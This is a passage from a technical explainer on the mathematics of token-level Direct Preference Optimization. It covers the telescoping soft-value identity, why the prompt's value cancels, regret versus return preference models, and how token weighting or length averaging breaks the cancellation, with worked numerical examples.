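
ℓ_2 = r_2 + V*(s_3) − V*(s_2)

V*(s_1) appears with a plus sign in the first line and a minus sign in the second. V*(s_2) does the same in the second and third lines. Adding the lines therefore gives

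ℓ_0 + ℓ_1 + ℓ_2 = r_0 + r_1 + r_2 + V*(s_3) − V*(s_0)

Since s_3 is a terminal state, V*(s_3) is zero. The same cancellation works for a response of any length T with return R:

ℓ_0 + ℓ_1 + … + ℓ_{T−1} = R − V*(s_0)

The calculation assumes that a text and a token determine the next text. If the next text also depended on chance, the first line would contain the expected value of V*(s_1), while the second would subtract the value of the state that actually occurred, and the two would generally differ. The calculation also assumes that nothing of value follows the end of a response, which removes V*(s_3).

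The third is that every line has the same weight. Doubling the second line, for instance, would leave −V*(s_1) and +V*(s_2) in the total. This matters for methods that weight parts of a response differently, such as *2D-DPO* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024), which multiplies the log-ratios in each sentence by a quality score.

In the tree with A and B, β is 1, V*(s_0) is 0.956, and the values after a first A and a first B are log 3 and log 2, or 1.099 and 0.693. The identity gives these log-ratios:

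| Response | First token's log-ratio | Second token's log-ratio | Sum | Return | Return − V*(s_0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.143 | 0.288 | 0.431 | 1.386 | 0.431 |
| AB | 0.143 | −0.405 | −0.262 | 0.693 | −0.262 |
| BA | −0.262 | 0.916 | 0.654 | 1.609 | 0.654 |
| BB | −0.262 | −0.693 | −0.956 | 0 | −0.956 |

(The entries for BB seem to add up to −0.955 only because of rounding.)

One can check the entries directly from the probabilities. The probability of starting with A is 9/13 under the optimal policy and 0.6 under the reference model, which gives a log-ratio of 0.143. After A, the probabilities of a second A are 2/3 and 1/2, for a log-ratio of 0.288.

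When B is the first token, its log-ratio is negative because choosing it lowers the soft value from 0.956 to 0.693. If A follows, A's log-ratio is 0.916, the largest in the tree.

How much credit each token gets also depends on β. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy produces BA 76% of the time, so it must start with B more often than the reference model does, and the log-ratio of B becomes positive. The rewards and the reference model are the same in both cases, so a token's log-ratio can't measure the quality of the token alone.

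The identity also requires the policy to be optimal for the reward in question. A log-ratio between two other distributions need not follow that reward. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026) show this in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value* for training methods that score a token by how much its probability changes when the model is given extra information, such as a solution or a critique.

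In a test on competition mathematics, each token's score came from comparing its probability given a helpful explanation with its probability given a misleading one. Correct answers outscored incorrect ones 50.5% of the time, no better than chance. Training with these scores in five ways gave accuracies between 24% and 34%, compared with 64% for training on the final result alone. In a biology test where the extra information was the correct answer, the scores separated correct from incorrect answers, and training on them helped.

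### A second proof from the whole response

The formula that Rafailov and colleagues used in 2023 leads to the same sum without the one-step identity. For a complete response y with return R, its rearranged form is

β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = R − β log Z(x)

By the chain rule of probability, π*(y|x) and π_ref(y|x) are products of next-token probabilities. The logarithm of their ratio is therefore the sum of the token log-ratios, and the left-hand side is ℓ_0 + ℓ_1 + … + ℓ_{T−1}. On the right-hand side, β log Z(x) equals V*(s_0), so the equation is the same as the telescoping sum.

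The second proof is shorter because it leaves out the intermediate values. It gives the total for a response but not how that total divides among the tokens, which the one-step identity shows.

Going in the other direction shows that the two derivations have the same optimal policy. Start with the token-level policy, multiply its probabilities along a response, and use the telescoping sum. The result is

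π_ref(y|x) · exp((R − V*(s_0))/β)

Since exp(V*(s_0)/β) is Z(x), this is the optimal distribution over whole responses derived in 2023. Choosing each token optimally therefore produces responses with the same probabilities as choosing whole responses optimally.

Both derivations also give the same loss. Each replaces the reward of a response with its implicit reward plus a number that depends only on the prompt, then puts the difference between two responses' rewards into the Bradley–Terry model. Computing the DPO loss requires adding token log-probabilities in either case, because a language model outputs probabilities for one token at a time.

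The 2024 paper's recap of the whole-response formulas omits a β and has the wrong Z term, but these errors don't affect the token-level proof, which starts from the Bellman equations and doesn't use those formulas. With the printed −Z(x), AA's reward would be 0.431 − 2.6, or about −2.17, instead of 1.386. The wrong term cancels between two responses to the same prompt, so the mistake wouldn't show in the printed loss.

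### Partial responses

Nothing forces the sum to run to the end of a response. Stopping after t tokens leaves the value of the text reached so far:

ℓ_0 + … + ℓ_{t−1} = r_0 + … + r_{t−1} + V*(s_t) − V*(s_0)

For a partial response, β times the log-ratio equals the reward collected so far plus the change in soft value since the prompt.

Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization for Language Models*, prove this by the chain rule, as the basis of a training method. Their Theorem 3.1 concerns the probability that a response begins with a given prefix y_{<t}, meaning its first t tokens:

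π*(y_{<t}|x) = π_ref(y_{<t}|x) · exp(V(x,y_{<t})) / Z(x)

The proof adds up the optimal probabilities of all complete responses that begin with the prefix. The reference probability of each response is the probability of the prefix times the probability of the remaining tokens given the prefix. The prefix's probability is the same in every term, so it factors out of the sum. The remaining sum is the average of exp(R/β) over the reference model's continuations of the prefix, and Choi and colleagues define V as the logarithm of this average.

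Their V is the reward so far plus V*, all divided by β. For a finished response, V is therefore R/β, whereas V* is zero. This difference is only one of convention. Choi and colleagues assign a single reward to the whole response and include it in the value of the finished text, while the token-level process gives the same reward when the policy chooses the last token. The theorem also covers steps longer than a token, and in their mathematics experiments each step is a complete reasoning step.

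*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* derives the token version from the same kind of sum. A token's optimal probability is the optimal probability of the prefix that ends with it, divided by that of the prefix just before it. The one-step identity is therefore the difference between the identities for two consecutive prefixes.

One can also keep a running total. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) starts the total at β log Z and adds β times the log-ratio of each token, so the total equals the reward when the response ends. For BA, the total starts at 0.956, falls to 0.693 after B, which is the soft value of the unfinished text, and rises to 1.609 after A.

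Without V*(s_0), the running total still gives the differences between prefixes, but all of its values are off by the same amount. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) avoids the unknown constant by defining the reward of a response as β times its log-ratio under some trained model. The reference probabilities then cancel in the normalizer:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) = 1

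The starting value for this reward is zero, and the summed log-ratio of any prefix equals the prefix's soft value. A model trained only on judgements of complete responses can therefore score unfinished ones. How useful these scores are depends on how well the log-ratio of a complete response reflects its quality.

Rafailov and colleagues applied the prefix identity to search in 2024. Some programs generate several partial responses and keep those that look most promising according to a separately trained value function. Suppose that the program ranks partial responses by their reward so far, plus β times their log-probability under the reference model, plus the soft value of the text reached. Substituting the identity turns this ranking score into

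V*(s_0) + β log π*(y_{<t}|x)

The paper prints a minus sign before V*(s_0), but the starting value doesn't affect the ranking because it is the same for every candidate. So the best partial response is the one with the highest probability under the optimal policy.

They tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained by DPO to summarise Reddit posts. Keeping the five most probable partial summaries at each step of the search, instead of one, raised the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10–15%, as judged by GPT-4. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate. The researchers took this as a sign that the search was exploiting errors in the learned reward. The identity doesn't rule this out, because a trained model is optimal only for its own implicit reward.

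### Discounted rewards

The sum still telescopes if later rewards and penalties count for less. Let each further token reduce their weight by a factor γ below one. The soft action value is then r_t + γV*(s_{t+1}), and the one-step identity becomes

ℓ_t = r_t + γV*(s_{t+1}) − V*(s_t)

Adding these lines as they stand would leave part of every intermediate value behind. Multiplying line t by γ^t fixes this. The first line then contains γV*(s_1), and the second, after multiplication by γ, contains −γV*(s_1). For a complete response,

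Σ_t γ^t ℓ_t = Σ_t γ^t r_t − V*(s_0)

Here V* is the optimal value for the discounted problem. In the tree with γ = 0.9, it is 0.858 at the prompt. The log-ratios for AA are 0.130 and 0.288, and their discounted sum is 0.130 + 0.9 · 0.288 = 0.389. The discounted return is 0.9 · 1.386 = 1.248, and subtracting 0.858 from it also gives 0.389.

With discounting, the starting value no longer equals the logarithm of the normalizer of the whole response. Averaging the exponentials of the discounted returns over the four responses and taking the logarithm gives 0.846, slightly below the starting value of 0.858. The chain-rule proof also fails, because a discounted sum of token log-ratios is no longer the log-ratio of the response.

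In *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) use the discounted sum in a variant of DPO. They had noticed that DPO changes a model's next-token probabilities most near the beginning of a response. Their loss multiplies each token's log-ratio by γ^t, which gives early tokens more influence. They also considered linear, polynomial, step and cosine schedules, but chose exponential decay because it was simple and effective. Exponential decay is also the schedule that corresponds to a constant discount factor.

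Their models beat ordinary DPO by 5.9 to 8.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 3.3 to 9.7 on Arena-Hard, two tests in which another language model judges the answers. Shao and colleagues note that the decay also counteracts DPO's tendency to produce long answers, which could account for some of the improvement. The gains therefore don't show that people discount late tokens when they compare responses.

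### Path consistency and trajectory balance

The identity was known well before it was applied to language models. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues proved both the one-step version and the discounted sum, for policies that earn a bonus for entropy, in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Their equations contain log π* instead of the log-ratio because their setup has no reference model. They observed that earlier papers had the formulas for the optimal policy and its values but hadn't stated how the two were related along a sequence of actions.

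In soft reinforcement learning, the sum holds for every sequence, including ones that the optimal policy would rarely choose, because the log-probability of a poor action accounts for exactly the value lost by taking it. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no such equation. Its optimal value for a state assumes that every later action is the best one, so we can infer little about that value from the rewards that follow a poor action.

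Nachum and colleagues turned this into a training method, path consistency learning. One network represents the policy and another the values. For a stretch of actions, the method adjusts both networks to reduce the squared difference between the two sides of the identity. The data can come from the current policy or from old recordings, because the identity doesn't depend on how the actions were chosen.

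They also proved the converse: a policy and a value function that satisfy the one-step identity for every state and action must be the optimal ones. For text, the proof takes a few lines. Solve the identity for the policy:

π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp((r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s))/β)

These probabilities must add up to one over all tokens, so V(s) must satisfy the soft Bellman equation. Since V is zero at the terminal states, solving the equation backward through the tree gives only one solution, V*.

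Trajectory balance came from a different field. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, builds an object such as a molecule step by step and aims to produce each object with a probability proportional to a given positive score. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, proposed training it on complete construction paths. If only one path leads to each object, as with text, the condition for an object y with score w(y) is

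Z · π(y) = w(y)

The loss is the square of log Z + log π(y) − log w(y), where log Z is a trainable number. Whitammer and colleagues found it helpful to adjust this number faster than the rest of the network. Training doesn't require computing the sum that defines Z. If the loss is zero for every object y, then Z π(y) = w(y). Summing this equation over all objects gives Z on the left, because the probabilities add up to one, and the total of all scores on the right, so the trained Z must equal the normalizer.

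Setting the score to π_ref(y|x) · exp(R/β), taking logarithms and multiplying by β recovers the telescoping sum. Relative trajectory balance, a loss from 2024, uses this score. Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2025) proved in *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* that this loss equals a version of path consistency learning with a reference policy, up to a constant factor of β². The two correspond through V(s_0) = β log Z.

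The equivalence also settled a disagreement about experimental results. The inventors of relative trajectory balance had reported that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty missed parts of the target distribution in a two-dimensional test. Deleu and colleagues found that the rewards in this test did not add up to the intended score. With corrected rewards and training data from other policies, a simple reinforcement-learning algorithm reproduced the target as accurately as relative trajectory balance.

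When several paths lead to the same object, as with molecules, the reward needs a correction for the number of ways to reach each state. *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (2024) gives this correction and proves a similar equivalence for parts of a path. For text the correction is zero, because only one path leads to each text.

Training on whole paths differs from training on single steps because errors in the intermediate values cancel in a whole-path sum. Suppose a program has learned everything in the tree correctly except the value of the text A, which it sets 0.5 too high. The one-step identity for AA is then off by −0.5 at the first token and +0.5 at the second, but the sum is still correct.

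Singh and Belilovsky (2026), in *RL Post-Training Diffusion Language Models Along Their Own Generation Paths*, make this argument for models that fill in masked positions in varying order. Their method penalises the error at each sampled step, and they report that this sustains learning better than a loss on the whole answer. It raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model by 9.9 points on school mathematics problems and by 72.6 points on small Sudoku puzzles. Their estimates of the intermediate values are approximate. Part of the loss pulls them toward the average reward of answers sampled from the model being trained, which generally differs from the soft value.

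## Why the starting value cancels when two responses share a prompt

The telescoping sum gives the return of a response in terms of its log-ratios and one unknown, the soft value of the prompt. This value cancels when we subtract the returns of two responses to the same prompt.

### From two returns to the DPO loss

Let the preferred response have N tokens and return R_w, and let the rejected one have M tokens and return R_l. Write L_w and L_l for β times their summed log-ratios under the optimal policy. The telescoping sum, solved for the return, gives

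R_w = L_w + V*(s_0)

R_l = L_l + V*(s_0)

Substituting both into the Bradley–Terry model gives

p(w preferred to l) = σ(R_w − R_l) = σ(L_w + V*(s_0) − L_l − V*(s_0)) = σ(L_w − L_l)

The starting value is the same in both lines because it doesn't depend on the response. It cancels even if the responses have different lengths, because each return contains exactly one starting value.

As in 2023, the last step replaces π* with the trainable policy π_θ. For one recorded comparison, the token-level DPO loss is

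−log σ( Σ_{t=0}^{N−1} β log[π_θ(a_t^w|s_t^w)/π_ref(a_t^w|s_t^w)] − Σ_{t=0}^{M−1} β log[π_θ(a_t^l|s_t^l)/π_ref(a_t^l|s_t^l)] )

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues obtain the loss by minimising the KL divergence between the recorded preferences and the preferences that the policy implies. For a single recorded choice, this divergence is minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy assigns to the choice. The result is the 2023 DPO loss, with each response's log-ratio written as a sum over tokens. The loss printed in the paper still contains π* where π_θ belongs.

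In the tree with A and B, the summed log-ratios are 0.431 for AA and −0.956 for BB. They differ by 1.386, or log 4, so AA should win with probability σ(log 4) = 0.8. The returns, log 4 and 0, give the same probability. Z = 2.6 cancels because the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of AA by 4/2.6 and that of BB by 1/2.6, and the ratio of these factors is 4.

Training usually starts with π_θ equal to π_ref, so every log-ratio is zero, the predicted preference is 0.5, and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If judges choose AA over BB 80% of the time, the optimal policy has an average loss of −0.8 log 0.8 − 0.2 log 0.2, or 0.500. No prediction can have a lower average loss on these choices, because the judges are inconsistent.

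### Responses to different prompts

A second prompt has two possible responses. The reference model assigns probability 0.1 to a good response with return log 4 and 0.9 to a poor response with return 0. With β still equal to 1, Z is 0.1 · 4 + 0.9 · 1 = 1.3, half its value at the first prompt. The log-ratio of the good response is log(4/1.3), or 1.124.

AA has the same return, log 4, as the good response to the second prompt, so the Bradley–Terry model gives it a probability of 0.5 against that response. The log-ratios instead give σ(0.431 − 1.124) = σ(−0.693) = 1/3. The error comes from the starting values, which differ by log 2.6 − log 1.3 = log 2. Adding log 2 to the difference in log-ratios restores the correct probability of 0.5.

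For any two prompts x_1 and x_2, the comparison of log-ratios amounts to

L_1 − L_2 = (R_1 − R_2) − (V*(x_1) − V*(x_2))

So a response to the prompt with the higher starting value looks worse than it should, given its return. At the first prompt, the reference model already has a good chance of writing a high-reward response, so the optimal policy doesn't raise the probability of AA much. At the second prompt, good responses are rare, and the optimal policy roughly triples the probability of the one good response.

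More training would not correct this. Suppose judges compare all the responses to both prompts with one another, always by return. To match all their choices, a policy would need each log-ratio to equal the return minus a constant, with the same constant for both prompts. But the probabilities at each prompt must add up to one, which requires a constant of log 2.6 at the first prompt and log 1.3 at the second. No policy can meet both requirements, and a compromise between them can also distort comparisons within each prompt.

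*Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) treats DPO's restriction to a single prompt as a limitation and also contrasts responses to different prompts. If people judge by return, such a contrast is exact only when the two prompts have equal starting values or when the loss corrects for the difference. Different prompts can have equal starting values, but a developer usually can't check this because nobody computes Z.

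### Branching from a shared text

The starting state can be any text h that both responses share, such as a conversation up to the turn where they diverge. The telescoping sum from h onward equals the rewards after h minus V*(h). Both continuations have the same V*(h), so it cancels just as the value of the prompt did.

A program may also count the log-ratios of the shared tokens. They appear in both sums, so subtraction removes them. This holds for any policy, optimal or not, so the shared tokens affect neither the loss nor its gradient. For example, AA and AB share the first token A. Their complete log-ratios differ by 0.431 − (−0.262) = 0.693, and the log-ratios of their second tokens alone differ by 0.288 − (−0.405) = 0.693. Both calculations give a probability of 2/3 that AA is preferred to AB. Comparing AA with AB therefore does not directly change the probability that the policy starts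 with A. That probability may still change during training, because a network uses the same parameters for many texts.

*DiaTool-DPO* (2025) applies preference training to assistants that call software tools in the course of a conversation. Its two conversations in a pair begin with the same user request and the same list of available tools, so they have the same starting state. (User replies and tool outputs after that point can be random, which adds terms of their own.)

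*BranPO* (2026), which trains agents for long tasks, branches later. It keeps the first part of an attempt fixed and generates good and bad endings for it, which avoids regenerating the beginning. It is a form of reinforcement learning, but its update for a pair of endings points in approximately the same direction as the gradient of a DPO loss on those endings. The update and the gradient differ in scale, and *BranPO* adds a separate KL penalty.

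Choosing a late branching point can also make the comparison more informative. *SDPO* (Ma, Kong and colleagues, 2025) trains agents for social conversations such as negotiations. Earlier methods compared whole conversations generated separately, so a higher score could be due to a more agreeable partner. The loss also penalised every turn of the worse conversation, including the good ones. *SDPO* instead uses GPT-4o to find the turn where a poor conversation went wrong. It then generates five new conversations from the history before that turn and keeps the best one if it scores higher than the original.

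### Responses that stop early

V*(s_0) cancels when both responses start at the same state, but the telescoping sum also contains the soft value of the last state, which drops out only if that state is terminal. Rafailov and colleagues therefore require the responses to start at the same state and end at a terminal one when they conclude that DPO can learn the optimal policy for any token rewards.

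If a developer cuts the two responses after n and m tokens, the difference in log-ratios becomes

L_w − L_l = (R_w − R_l) + V*(s_n^w) − V*(s_m^l)

where R_w and R_l now include only the rewards collected before the cut. In the tree, cut every response after its first token, so that judges compare A with B. Neither token carries a reward, so a judge who counts only rewards received so far has no preference. The log-ratios are 0.143 and −0.262. They differ by 0.405, or log 1.5, which gives A a probability of 0.6. The whole difference comes from the two possible futures, since V*(A) is log 3 and V*(B) is log 2.

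If judges count only the rewards so far, training on this comparison produces the wrong policy. They choose A and B equally often, so the loss pushes the two log-ratios toward equality. Because the probabilities must add up to one, both log-ratios become zero, and the policy starts with A 60% of the time, as the reference model does, instead of the optimal 69.2%. If judges instead consider what could follow and choose A 60% of the time, minimizing the loss gives the optimal probability.

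When only one response is cut short, its soft value at the cut remains in the difference. Comparing the unfinished A with the complete response BB gives a difference of 0.143 + 0.956 = 1.099, or log 3, which equals V*(A), even though neither response has received any reward.

A maximum length doesn't cause this problem if it is part of the task. If generation always stops after 1,000 tokens, the text at that point is terminal and its future value is zero. The problem arises when the response could have continued but the developer cut it short for training.

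Ma and colleagues shorten their conversations to segments of equal length. GPT-4o selects the turns that made the better conversation succeed, then they take the same number of turns from the worse one and apply the DPO loss to the two segments. The lengths must match because of their objective, which they adapt from *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024). It penalises differences in how often two policies visit each combination of conversation history and reply. A single constant Z normalises all these combinations, so β log Z enters the return once per turn. If the two conversations have T_w and T_l turns, the comparison contains (T_w − T_l) · β log Z, which vanishes only when the lengths are equal. The 2024 method instead normalised for length, which Ma and colleagues consider heuristic.

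In the token-level process, matching the lengths doesn't remove the soft values at the cut. The prefixes A and B are equally long, but log 1.5 remains. Ma and colleagues still found that their method worked well in practice. In conversations between two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, it averaged 8.56 out of 10 for reaching the assigned goal, compared with 7.95 for DPO on single turns and 8.29 for the better of two methods that used whole conversations. These figures come from a single test run, and the methods also used different training data, so the effect of cutting the conversations is unclear.

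The grouped loss in *2D-DPO* violates both conditions. *2D-DPO* pairs the highest-scoring sentences of the preferred response with the lowest-scoring sentences of the rejected one and applies a separate Bradley–Terry model to each pair. Paired sentences can come from different places in the two responses, so they usually follow different texts and end before their responses do. Even without the quality scores that weight the log-ratios, each pair would therefore contain four soft values, two for the starts and two for the ends. The complete method scored about one percentage point higher than DPO on Arena-Hard, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly two points either way. Such a loss can evidently train a usable model, but the return-based derivation doesn't justify it.

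### Judging by regret instead of return

The probabilities of 1/3 for the two prompts and 0.6 for the two prefixes are errors only if people judge by return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge by regret, meaning how much the choices in a segment reduced the best total still attainable. A segment is any stretch of states and actions, complete or not. When each action has only one possible result,

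regret = V*(first state) − (rewards in the segment + V*(last state))

The probability of preferring segment A to segment B is the logistic function of B's regret minus A's regret. Knox and colleagues use the ordinary optimal value, without a KL penalty, so a segment of optimal choices has zero regret and any other segment has positive regret. The optimal advantages in a segment sum to the negative of its regret.

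Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, turn this assumption into a training method. Its main version gives the policy a bonus for entropy and has no reference model. In an appendix they replace the bonus with a KL penalty, which makes each optimal advantage equal to β times a log-ratio. The assumption about judges then leads directly to

p(segment 1 preferred to segment 2) = σ(L_1 − L_2)

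Hejna and colleagues' derivation begins with advantages and never reconstructs a return, so no starting value has to cancel. They describe the resulting loss as essentially a multi-step generalisation of DPO. Apart from a discount factor, it is the same token-level DPO loss that Rafailov and colleagues derived from returns the following year.

The two assumptions agree on ordinary DPO data. If both segments begin in the same state, their regrets contain the same first value. If both end in terminal states, the last values are zero. The difference in regrets is then the difference in returns with its sign reversed, and the preference probabilities are identical. Knox and colleagues pointed this out for the ordinary value in 2022, with the further condition that actions have deterministic results. For three of the comparisons above, the assumptions predict the following probabilities of preferring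 the first option:

| Comparison | Judging by return | Judging by regret, with the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| AA and BB | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| AA and the good response to the second prompt | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| The unfinished texts A and B | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Each assumption is a claim about what people notice. If they judge by return, they add up the rewards within a segment and ignore how promising the situation was before and after it. In one of Knox and colleagues' examples, each step has a reward of −1 until a traveller reaches a goal. Two two-step segments both have a return of −2, although one heads toward the goal and the other away from it, so a person judging by return would be indifferent. In another example, one car speeds toward a brick wall while another escapes a likely crash with a scrape. A person judging by return would prefer the first car, because the scrape is penalised and the first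 car hasn't crashed yet. Most people would presumably choose the second.

Judging by regret requires more knowledge, because people must recognise good and bad choices. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that people are less likely to do this where they lack expertise. When chance affects the outcome, people must also judge the decision instead of the result. A winning lottery ticket has a high return, but buying it may still have been a poor choice. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, and that training or the design of the questions can influence which they use.

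The direct evidence favours regret, but it comes from a simple setting. Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a grid world, where an agent moves between squares, and found that regret predicted them better than return did. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) repeats this finding but notes that return remains attractive because it makes a reward function simpler to learn.

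Most of Hejna and colleagues' experiments don't test the assumption, because in their main robotics tests a program used regret to generate the preferences. They also ran four tests with human preferences, in simulated walking and hopping, and the results were mixed. On one hopping dataset, their method scored 109, and a method that first learned a reward and then used reinforcement learning scored 89. On one walking dataset, their method scored 48 and the other scored 72. They suggest that the walking preferences may not follow regret closely, because a single person labelled the data using rules planned in advance. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) still builds on the regret-based model with a KL penalty.

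For chatbots, the choice of assumption matters once a conversation has several turns. RLHF developers commonly train the model to maximise the score of each reply as though the conversation ended there. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that this is hard to justify if the score is a reward, since rewards from later turns should also count. If people judge by regret, the score is an advantage, which already includes the reply's effect on the rest of the conversation, so choosing the reply with the highest score is correct.

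This interpretation depends on whether people can foresee the rest of the conversation. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, doubt that they can. A direct answer usually looks better than a request for more details, but the request may be better if the chatbot lacks information it needs. A judge can't easily tell without seeing how the user responds and what the chatbot does next. Lang and colleagues therefore ask judges to compare complete conversations that begin from the same context.

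## Why weighting or averaging tokens breaks the cancellation

The telescoping sum gives every token's log-ratio the same weight. Many variants of DPO change these weights, either to emphasise the tokens that seem to matter most or to keep long responses from counting more than short ones. *GAW-PO* (2026), for example, gives each token of the rejected response a weight between 0 and 1, so that training penalises some of them less.

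### What unequal weights leave behind

As before, ℓ_t is β times the log-ratio of token a_t under the optimal policy. Multiply the one-step identity by a weight w_t:

w_t ℓ_t = w_t r_t + w_t V*(s_{t+1}) − w_t V*(s_t)

When neighbouring tokens have different weights, the soft value between them no longer cancels. Adding the lines over a complete response gives

Σ_t w_t ℓ_t = Σ_t w_t r_t − w_0 V*(s_0) + Σ_{t≥1} (w_{t−1} − w_t) V*(s_t)

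In the tree with A and B, let the first token have weight 1 and the second weight 2. The weighted log-ratios add up to 0.718 for AA and −1.649 for BB, a difference of 2.367. The weighted rewards are 2 · log 4 for AA and 0 for BB, a difference of 2.773. The gap between these differences is 0.405, which is V*(A) − V*(B), or log 3 − log 2.

With weighting, the optimal policy's log-ratios no longer predict the judges' choices. The weighted log-ratios give a probability of 0.914 that AA is chosen over BB, but judges who compare returns choose AA with probability 0.8, and judges who compared weighted returns would choose it with probability 0.941.

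V*(s_0) cancels between two responses only if their first tokens have the same weight. If the first token has weight 1 in the preferred response and 0.5 in the rejected one, as *GAW-PO* allows, half of V*(s_0) remains in the comparison.

### Dividing by length

A common variant replaces each summed log-ratio with its average over the response's tokens. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, gives the usual reason, which is that the difference between two responses' sums grows with the number of tokens and so partly reflects length instead of quality.

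Because the sum telescopes, the summed log-ratio under the optimal policy equals the return minus V*(s_0), however many tokens the response has. A trained network is not optimal, though, and small changes to many tokens can add up, so the concern is about training in practice.

Averaging gives all tokens in a response the same weight, so the intermediate values cancel. But the weight is 1/N for a preferred response of N tokens and 1/M for a rejected one of M tokens. With L_w and L_l for the summed log-ratios times β, and R_w and R_l for the returns,

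L_w/N − L_l/M = R_w/N − R_l/M + V*(s_0) · (1/M − 1/N)

The starting value remains whenever the lengths differ, even though the responses share a prompt.

Suppose a prompt has a starting value of 5, and two responses to it, one of 10 tokens and one of 100, both have a return of 2. Each summed log-ratio, times β, is 2 − 5 = −3, so ordinary DPO predicts an even choice. Dividing these sums by the number of tokens gives −0.3 for the short response and −0.03 for the long one, which favours the long response by 0.27. The average reward per token instead favours the short response by 0.18, since it is 0.2 for the short response and 0.02 for the long one. If both returns were 8, the averaged log-ratios, times β, would be 0.3 and 0.03, which favours the short response. Averaging divides the difference between a response's return and the prompt's value by the response's length, so when two returns are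 equal, it favours the longer response if they are below that value and the shorter one if they are above it.

What does such a loss train a policy to do if judges go by return? Let b be the number that multiplies the average log-ratio in the loss. A policy that matches all the judges' choices must satisfy, for some constant c that depends only on the prompt,

(b/|y|) · log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = R(y) − c

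where |y| is the length of the response. This is the DPO relation with β replaced by b/|y|. Both *Limite 1B* and *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026), which applies the averaged loss to a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, set this number to 5. A 50-token response then has an effective β of 0.1, and a 500-token response one of 0.01. If the return exceeds c by 0.1, the policy multiplies the probability of the short response by 2.7 and that of the long one by about 22,000. No single β in the original objective produces this policy unless all responses have the same length.

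Experiments with averaging have had mixed results. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduces a family of open models, compares averaged DPO with ordinary DPO and with SimPO, a method that averages log-probabilities and uses no reference model. Only averaged DPO improved on the starting checkpoint, and the final models were trained with it. *SimPO* (2024) reports in an appendix that averaging helped DPO significantly in only one case, where the preference data had a strong length bias. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024), all three methods scored about the same with their best settings, but averaged DPO and SimPO did better across the range of settings tried. Averaging may therefore make good settings easier to find without raising the best attainable score.

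### Putting the weights into the penalty

One can recover an exact cancellation by changing the objective. Suppose that the policy pays β · w(s) times the KL divergence for its choice at state s, so that some choices cost more to change than others. The soft Bellman equations still hold at each state with β · w(s) in place of β. Write U for the resulting optimal value. The one-step identity becomes

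β · w(s_t) · log[π*(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)] = r_t + U(s_{t+1}) − U(s_t)

The right-hand side has no weights, so it telescopes, and the weighted log-ratios add up to the return minus U(s_0). With weights 1 and 2 in the tree, the values are

U(A) = 2 log(0.5 · √4 + 0.5 · √2) = 1.070

U(B) = 2 log(0.25 · √5 + 0.75 · √1) = 0.539

U(s_0) = log(0.6 · exp(1.070) + 0.4 · exp(0.539)) = 0.890

The new optimal policy picks A first 71.8% of the time and, after a first A, picks A again 58.6% of the time, compared with 69.2% and 66.7% under equal weights. The weighted log-ratios of AA and BB now differ by exactly log 4, the difference in their returns.

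The second token has twice the weight, but its probabilities move less from the reference model than they did before. This is because a larger weight in the loss acts as a larger penalty on moving away from it at that token.

This gives a second exact justification for the discounted loss of Shao and colleagues, which weights the token at position t by γ^t. If judges compare undiscounted returns, the loss trains the policy that is optimal when only the penalty shrinks with position.

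This repair requires the weight to be fixed before the policy chooses the token. Suppose that at some state the reference model gives A and B a probability of 1/2 each, no reward is at stake, β is 1, and a departure has weight 2 if the token is A but weight 1 if it is B. A policy that chooses A with probability p pays

2p · log(2p) + (1 − p) · log(2(1 − p))

At p = 1/2 the penalty is zero. At p = 0.347 it is −0.079, which amounts to a bonus for moving away from the reference model even though the reward does not increase. When the weights depend on the chosen token, the penalty is no longer a divergence, and the optimal policy no longer has the simple exponential form.

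### Weights taken from attention

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) use weights of this kind in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*. They show the reference model both responses, ask it which is better, and record how strongly its one-letter answer attends to each token. (Attention is the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens.) They repeat this with the responses in the opposite order, average the results, and scale the weights so that their mean within each response is one.

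Their derivation follows the 2023 one. They define a weighted log-probability for a whole response,

log π̃(y|x) = Σ_t w_t log π(y_t|x, y_{<t})

and define π̃_ref from the reference model in the same way. The objective becomes the expected reward minus the average of β log(π̃/π̃_ref), and they take its solution to be

π̃*(y|x) = π̃_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

There is again a single Z(x), which cancels between two responses to one prompt.

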